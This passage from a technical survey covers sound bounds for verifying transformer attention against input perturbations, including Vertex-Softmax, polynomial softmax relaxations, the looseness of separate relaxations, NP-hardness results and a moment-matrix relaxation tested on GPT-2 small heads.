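3. Let ρ be the minimum. A coefficient below ρ must have its score at the upper end, since more weight on it would otherwise lower the average further. A coefficient above ρ must have its score at the lower end. If a coefficient equals ρ, either end gives the same average.
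4. After sorting the coefficients, the scores at their upper ends therefore belong to the m smallest coefficients, for some m from 0 to K.

A score box for 128 tokens has about 3.4 × 10^38 corners, but the verifier only has to check 129 of them. The algorithm sorts the coefficients, then evaluates these corners using running sums of yj and cj·yj for the upper and lower ends of each yj's range. Sorting takes O(K log K) time, and the other steps take O(K). For an upper bound, the verifier runs the same algorithm on −c and negates the result.

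In the example with values 0, 1 and 10, the coefficients are already in order, and there are four candidates:

| Scores at the upper end | Scores | c·p |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, −1) | 3.67 |
| First | (1, −1, −1) | 1.17 |
| First two | (1, 1, −1) | 1.10 |
| All | (1, 1, 1) | 3.67 |

The minimum is 1.10. Raising only the first score does not reach it, because the second coefficient, 1, is below 1.17, so giving it more weight lowers the average. When all the coefficients are 3, as in the two-token example, every candidate equals 3. The algorithm needs no separate constraint on the sum of the weights, because it considers only real softmax outputs.

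Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound lower bound that uses only c and the score intervals can be higher than the Vertex-Softmax bound. Some point in the score box attains the minimum, so a higher bound would be false there, and the intervals alone can't rule that point out. Improving on Vertex-Softmax requires more information about the scores or how they relate to the values.

### Using it in a verifier

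The complete verifier, Vertex-CROWN, gets its score intervals from CROWN. It then computes a lower bound on what each token's value contributes to the margin between the correct class and a wrong one, and uses these bounds as the coefficients c. Attention weights are never negative, so replacing each contribution with its lower bound cannot raise the total, and the result stays sound.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested it on small MNIST classifiers that have one attention layer and treat image patches as tokens. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified. This share is higher than certified accuracy, which also includes misclassified images in the denominator.

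| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 versus 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 versus 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 versus 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 versus 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when the network only distinguishes 0 from 1. With all ten digits, most images remain uncertified even at ε = 0.02. A proof then requires nine margins instead of one, and the network is less accurate, classifying 87.5% of the images correctly compared with 99.2% for two digits.

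The comparison with CROWN also overstates how much the exact minimum improves on the best earlier softmax bounds, because CROWN's relaxation was very loose on these networks. At ε = 0.05, its average lower bound on the margin was −74.5, while Vertex-CROWN's was −2.1. The tests with Wei and colleagues' logarithmic bounds used synthetic attention problems instead. With four tokens, those bounds certified 12.8% of the problems, a reimplementation of GaLileo certified 16.5%, and Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0%. With 32 or more tokens, neither Vertex-Softmax nor the logarithmic bounds certified any problems, although Vertex-Softmax still had the higher average lower bound.

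Alpha-CROWN is a stronger competitor because it tunes its relaxation for each problem. On one set of 24 small problems, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5%, while alpha-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier given ten minutes per problem each certified 50.0%. On attention blocks with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, alpha-CROWN certified 41.0% at ε = 0.03 and Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%. Vertex-CROWN took less than 0.1 seconds per problem in these tests, and alpha-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds.

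For networks with further ReLU layers after the attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each wrong class and keep the higher one. On a Fashion-MNIST network with 70.8% accuracy, this raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. On a similar MNIST network, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Almost all the extra time went into bounding the scores, values and later layers, and the sorting step took an estimated 0.0002 seconds.

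### What the score box leaves out

Suppose the two scores in the first example are always equal because the network computes them from the same quantity. Both weights are then 1/2 for every input. The score box still contains the point (1, −1), so Vertex-Softmax allows each weight to range over [0.119, 0.881]. Vertex-Softmax remains optimal among methods that use only the two intervals, since the intervals don't imply that the scores are equal.

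Vertex-CROWN also loses the relation between scores and values. Suppose two tokens have scores x and −x and values x and 0, with x in [−1, 1]. When the first token's value is negative, its weight p1 is below 1/2, so the output x·p1 never falls below −0.14. Vertex-CROWN combines the lowest value, −1, with the highest weight, 0.881, and gets a bound of −0.88. In a diagnostic test on tiny attention models with a single row of scores, the lower bound was on average 0.205 below the true minimum. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute 0.157 of this gap to the bounds on the values and 0.048 to the score box.

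A verifier can preserve relations between scores by writing them as polynomials in shared variables. Xie and Alanwar pass such polynomials through the softmax, starting from the differences between scores, which they compute exactly. Two equal scores have a difference of 0, so each weight is exactly 1/2. For three tokens, let d2 = s2 − s1 and d3 = s3 − s1. Then

p1 = sigmoid(−r), with r = d2 + log(1 + exp(d3 − d2)).

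Xie and Alanwar approximate the sigmoid and log(1 + exp(t)) by polynomials and add a bound on each approximation error. They avoid splitting softmax into exponentials and a reciprocal because, when the scores vary widely, the computed range of the denominator includes 0 and the reciprocal has no finite bound.

Xie and Alanwar tested the method on three scores centred at 1.5, 0 and −1, each of which could change by up to r. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the first weight provably stays the largest up to r = 0.75. With separate intervals for the weights, the verifier could prove this only up to 0.456. Polynomials of degree 1 raised the limit to 0.614 and degree 2 to 0.654, because the weights share variables and the verifier can subtract one from another without treating them as independent. Degree 4 reached only 0.622, because the verifier had to discard more terms to keep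 the result small. The scores varied independently, so the test does not measure the benefit of preserving relations between them. Their other softmax test, on a trained three-class classifier, also concerned output scores rather than attention.

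## Heads, coordinates and layers that share an input

Even if a verifier bounds every attention head as tightly as possible, it still has to combine the heads, and later layers mix the coordinates of their outputs. Most verifiers find a worst case for each piece separately and add the results, although these worst cases may occur on different inputs. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates how much this can loosen the bounds and introduces a relaxation that reduces the looseness within a single head. On GPT-2 small, the relaxation gave tighter bounds than CROWN for every head, but they were accurate only for very small perturbations.

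### Adding worst cases from different inputs

Suppose one head contributes x² to an output and another contributes −x², with x in [−1, 1]. The sum is always 0. A line above x² must be at least 1 at both ends of the interval, so it is also at least 1 at x = 0. A line above −x² is at least 0 at x = 0, so the two lines add up to at least 1 there, and no choice of lines gives an upper bound below 1. By the same argument, no choice gives a lower bound above −1.

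If the heads contribute x + x² and −x − x² instead, back-substitution cancels the two linear terms, but the upper bound is still 1. With six heads of each kind, the bound is 6. Transformer verifiers like those Liu and colleagues describe construct linear bounds one operation at a time, so they can cancel linear terms but not nonlinear ones.

Vertex-CROWN, the verifier built on Vertex-Softmax, also loses the linear cancellation between heads. For each head and each query row (the attention weights of one token), it computes the smallest possible contribution to the margin as a constant. It then adds these minima over all heads and rows, which means 240 minima for a layer with 12 heads and 20 tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi acknowledge that there may be no input that attains all of them at once.

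For example, suppose two rows have the same scores, x and 0, with x in [−1, 1]. The first token's weight p then ranges over [0.269, 0.731] in both rows. If one row contributes p to the margin and the other −p, the total is 0, but minimizing each row separately gives a lower bound of 0.269 − 0.731 = −0.46. Linear bounds give a much tighter lower bound of −0.014, because p stays within 0.0071 of the line 0.5 + 0.231x and this line cancels when the rows are added.

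Vertex-CROWN also computes a separate minimum for the residual connection, although that connection carries the same token vectors that the heads take as input. This may partly explain why alpha-CROWN certified more of the attention blocks with a residual connection than Vertex-CROWN did. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute that result to alpha-CROWN's adjustable slopes.

### How the loss grows with dimension

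The x² example is a small case of a general result. Let δ be a perturbation of length at most ρ, and consider a sum of squares

F(δ) = (g1·δ)² + … + (gm·δ)²,

where each gi is a fixed vector. Ataei's argument compares the true maximum of F with what a verifier gets by relaxing each square separately:

1. F(δ) equals δᵀQδ, where Q = g1g1ᵀ + … + gmgmᵀ. Its maximum over the ball is ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of Q.
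2. For each square, the verifier knows only that gi·δ lies between −ρ‖gi‖ and ρ‖gi‖. A line above the square must be at least ρ²‖gi‖² at both ends of this interval, and so also in the middle.
3. At δ = 0, all m quantities are in the middle of their intervals. The lines therefore add up to at least ρ²(‖g1‖² + … + ‖gm‖²) at this one point, and the final bound cannot be lower.
4. The sum in brackets is the trace of Q, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

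The separate relaxation is therefore too high by at least the trace of Q divided by its largest eigenvalue. Ataei calls this ratio the effective rank. It is 1 if all the gi point in the same direction, and m if they are perpendicular and equally long.

The squared length x1² + … + xd² over the unit ball is the extreme case. Its maximum is 1, but relaxing each coordinate separately lets every coordinate reach 1 at once, so the bound is d. A semidefinite relaxation gives the exact value because it can limit the sum of the squares directly.

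The result holds for any choice of lines, so alpha-CROWN's tuning cannot avoid the loss. In deeper networks, the slopes a verifier chooses in later layers change how much each earlier operation counts. Ataei shows that the leading part of the loss still does not depend on these slopes, as long as they approach the network's true derivatives as the ball shrinks.

Similarly, if one factor of a product can move by up to a from its unperturbed value and the other by up to b, relaxing the product separately adds at least ab to the bound, even if no perturbation moves both factors that far together.

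### Layer normalisation

To bound the division in layer normalisation, a verifier needs a bound on the variance, which is the average of a token's squared coordinates after centring. For a perturbation of length ρ in d dimensions, the curved part of the change in the variance is at most ρ²/d. Relaxing each squared coordinate separately gives a bound of (d − 1)ρ²/d. GPT-2 small's token vectors have 768 coordinates, so the separate relaxation overestimates this part by a factor of 767.

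This matters more for larger perturbations. Suppose a token vector has mean 0 and the perturbation radius ρ is 1% of its length. The variance can rise by at most 2.01%, of which 2% comes from the linear part and 0.01% from the curved part. Multiplying the curved part by 767 raises the bound to 9.67%. At a radius of 0.1%, the true maximum increase is 0.20% and the bound is 0.28%.

Zhang and colleagues write attention scores as polynomials in shared variables and use two constraints from layer normalisation. Before the learned scale and shift, the d normalised coordinates sum to 0 and their squares sum to almost exactly d, so no coordinate can exceed √(d − 1), which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small. This limit holds however loose the bounds from earlier layers are, so it stops errors from growing indefinitely with depth.

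A box with these limits still allows all 768 coordinates to reach 27.7 at once, which makes the squared length 767 times too large. Zhang and colleagues also keep the constraint that the coordinates sum to zero, which a box cannot express.

### Measuring the loss in GPT-2 blocks

A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small feed-forward network, each preceded by a layer normalisation in GPT-2. Ataei tested the theory on the part of a block's response that remains after subtracting its linear approximation at the unperturbed input. Each test perturbed one token entering a block and measured this remainder in the direction to which a particular head in the next block was most sensitive. The 132 tests covered four pairs of neighbouring blocks, with perturbation radii from 0.05% to 0.2% of the token vector's length.

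The theory predicted that relaxing operations separately would overestimate the remainder by a factor of 33 to 722, with a median of 140. The effective rank accounted for a median factor of 11. The other factor, about 14, arose because terms with opposite signs did not cancel and because the two quantities in a product rarely reached their extremes together.

At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as the predicted sum of separate maxima. Across tests, its looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the predictions. Most of the predicted excess came from the activation functions in the feed-forward network and the products of attention weights and values.

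These factors show that most of CROWN's bound on the remainder comes from combining worst cases that no single perturbation produces together. A verifier that follows perturbations through several blocks has to bound such a remainder at each one. The factors do not apply to CROWN's bound on a block's whole output, which also includes the linear part.

### Which attention problems are hard

No efficient method can remove the loss entirely, even for a single head. Ataei proves that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard with only two tokens, if one of them supplies the query and both vary in boxes. The problem remains NP-hard when the values are constant, so the difficulty comes entirely from the product of query and key.

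The proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The two token vectors encode the division, and their score is largest when the division is a maximum cut. The first token has value 1 and the second has value 0, so the output equals the first token's attention weight, which rises with the score. A program that could find the largest output could therefore find the largest cut.

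Approximation is also hard. If the score between the two tokens can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can always return an upper bound that is within 0.5% of the output's total range, unless P = NP. Both hardness results are for boxes. The problem is easy for two tokens in balls centred at zero with fixed values, but its complexity is still open for balls with more tokens or varying values.

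The problem becomes much easier if the query is fixed, which happens when the attacker cannot change the token at that position. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

exp(s1)·(v1 − λ) + … + exp(sK)·(vK − λ) > 0,

where sj and vj are the score and value of token j. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. If the tokens vary independently, adding the separate maxima gives the exact maximum of the sum. The solver then only has to find the λ at which this maximum is zero.

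For instance, let t range over [−0.1, 0.1], and suppose the first of two tokens has score t/2 and value 1 − 2t, while the second has score 0 and value 0. At λ = 0.585, the first term is largest at t = −0.1, where it equals 0.585, and the second term is −0.585. These values add up to 0, so 0.585 is the largest possible output.

The same method handles lists of word substitutions, even if the query word can change. The solver solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate query word. With 20 words and five candidates for each, there are about 95 trillion possible texts but only five problems to solve. This gives the exact worst case for a head whose inputs are the word vectors themselves. In later layers, the vectors at all positions depend on the same words, so they no longer vary independently.

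### One relaxation for a whole head

The two-token example also shows how much precision a verifier can lose by bounding weights and values separately, as Vertex-CROWN does. The first token's weight is at most 0.5125 and its value is at most 1.2, which gives an upper bound of 0.615 on the output. The output reaches only 0.585, because the weight is largest at t = 0.1 and the value at t = −0.1. The unperturbed output is 0.5, so the bound allows a rise of 0.115, which is 35% more than the true rise of 0.085. If t is limited to [−0.01, 0.01], the bound still allows 29% more than the true rise.

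A verifier that uses only the intervals cannot prove an upper bound below 0.615, because another head with the same score and value intervals could reach 0.615 if its score and value varied independently. A tighter bound has to use the dependency between the head's scores and values.

Ataei's relaxation keeps this relation by putting the perturbations of all tokens and all the attention weights in one moment matrix:

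- The scores are linear in the matrix entries that stand for products of query and key perturbations. The output is linear in the entries for products of weights and token perturbations.
- Each weight aj equals exp(tj), where tj is its score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. All the weights share the variable for this logarithm.
- The condition aj ≥ exp(tj) is convex, so the relaxation can impose it exactly. Optimisers call the corresponding convex set the exponential cone.
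- The condition aj ≤ exp(tj) is not convex. The relaxation replaces the exponential here by the straight line between the ends of its curve.
- The weights sum to 1, and the relaxation also multiplies this equation by the weights and token perturbations to get further constraints.
- The entry for aj² cannot exceed the straight line joining the ends of the parabola, the same limit that Lan and colleagues use for ReLU networks.

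Most of the softmax error comes from the straight line above the exponential. If a weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, this line is at most 0.0028 too high. Halving the perturbation, so that the weight lies between 0.475 and 0.525, reduces this error to 0.0007, about a quarter. Ataei proves that the error of the whole relaxation shrinks at least as fast as the square of the radius. In practice, this rate requires the limit on aj². Without it, the error in tests on small artificial heads shrank only slightly faster than the radius.

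The effect of this error also depends on the tokens' values, because excess weight on a token can raise the upper bound only if that token's value is above the head's average output. In GPT-2's heads, most of the possible excess weight is on tokens with low weights and low values, so it loosens the bound only slightly.

The relaxation gives the exact maximum on a head equivalent to the two-token example. For another head with two keys, Ataei proves that the relaxation's error is proportional to the square of the radius, so the general guarantee cannot be improved for this relaxation.

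### Results on GPT-2

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small (12 blocks with 12 heads each) on five short sentences. The tests let each token vector that a head reads vary within its own ball after layer normalisation, so they do not include the normalisation step.

The table gives the median gap between each upper bound and the head's largest output, as a percentage of the output's total range under perturbation. The radius is a percentage of each token vector's length. With a fixed query, the largest output is exact. Otherwise, it is the largest value a search found. "Separate" is a fast bound by Ataei that sets each value to its maximum and finds the worst attention weights the score intervals allow. The heads attended to five tokens.

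| Query | Radius | Separate | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 18.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Fixed | 1% | 19.3% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 2% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Perturbed | 0.1% | 20.5% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Perturbed | 0.2% | 21.3% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Perturbed | 0.5% | 23.3% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
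| Perturbed | 1% | 26.9% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The moment relaxation was tighter than CROWN and alpha-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons. CROWN's gap was typically about 4.5 times as large with a fixed query and 8 to 22 times as large with a perturbed one. Giving alpha-CROWN up to 500 optimisation steps hardly changed its results.

CROWN's absolute error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, or slightly faster, so the moment relaxation's practical advantage is a smaller error at each radius, not a faster rate of improvement. The relaxation also has a proven limit on its error, which CROWN lacks. With a perturbed query and a radius of 0.5% or more, even the fast separate bound had a smaller median gap than CROWN.

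The moment relaxation is useful only for a narrow range of perturbations. At radii up to 0.2%, it came within 10% of the output's range in every case with a perturbed query. In a larger set of tests, where heads attended to 5, 9 or 13 tokens, only 37% of cases met this standard at a radius of 1%, and 24% at 2%. GPT-2's attention scores are sensitive to small changes. At a radius of 1%, the upper limit on at least one attention weight was typically 14 times its lower limit, so the straight line above the exponential was very loose. Perturbations this small probably do not cover replacing a word.

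Ataei split the problem into cases by dividing the range of one token's score at a time, and solved 24 relaxations per head. At a radius of 1%, this lowered the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0% on one of the sentences.

Computation time also limits the relaxation. With a perturbed query, it took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for 5 tokens, and alpha-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. With a fixed query, the relaxation is unnecessary, because the exact method took about 0.13 seconds and the relaxation took about 10 seconds.

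The moment matrix has 193 rows for each token, plus one extra row. For GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens, it would have almost 200,000 rows and about 39 billion entries. Ataei proposes replacing it with many small matrices, one for each token that the head attends to. These keep the theoretical guarantee, and their total size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Ataei did not measure how much looser the bounds become.

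A semidefinite solver can also stop slightly below the correct maximum, which would make a certificate unsound. In a preliminary run, this happened in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore recalculates each GPT-2 bound so that it holds even when the solver's answer is inexact. The recalculation allows for rounding errors, but Ataei says that this is not a fully rigorous proof.

### Coupling several heads or layers

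The moment relaxation covers one head at a time, so it would not cancel x² against −x² if the two terms came from different heads. The weights of several heads could in principle go into the same matrix, but this would enlarge a problem that already takes a lot of computation to solve. Ataei leaves the coupling of a whole block to future work. No published work appears to test, on a trained transformer, a sound relaxation that jointly bounds the curved terms of several softmax heads or layers.

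Zhang and colleagues take the nearest approach. If two heads contribute e1² and −e1², these terms cancel exactly in their polynomials. In deeper layers, however, their linear approximation leaves the nonlinear terms of all earlier heads in the remainder. They estimate this remainder by running the complete network on samples, so the estimate includes cancellations between heads, but it is not a strict proof.

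Some properties of several heads can be checked without coupling them. Zhang and colleagues ask whether every head in a group keeps its most-attended token under every allowed perturbation. This holds exactly when it holds for each head separately, so checking the heads one at a time loses no precision. Separate checks can lose precision when the heads' contributions are added to a margin, because a large contribution from one head can make up for a small one from another.

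They applied this test to two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, and with changes of up to 0.0005 in each coordinate, one head provably kept its most-attended token in all 60. The other did so in only one sentence, so the pair passed in only that one. A different pair of heads passed in all 60, even with changes twice as large.
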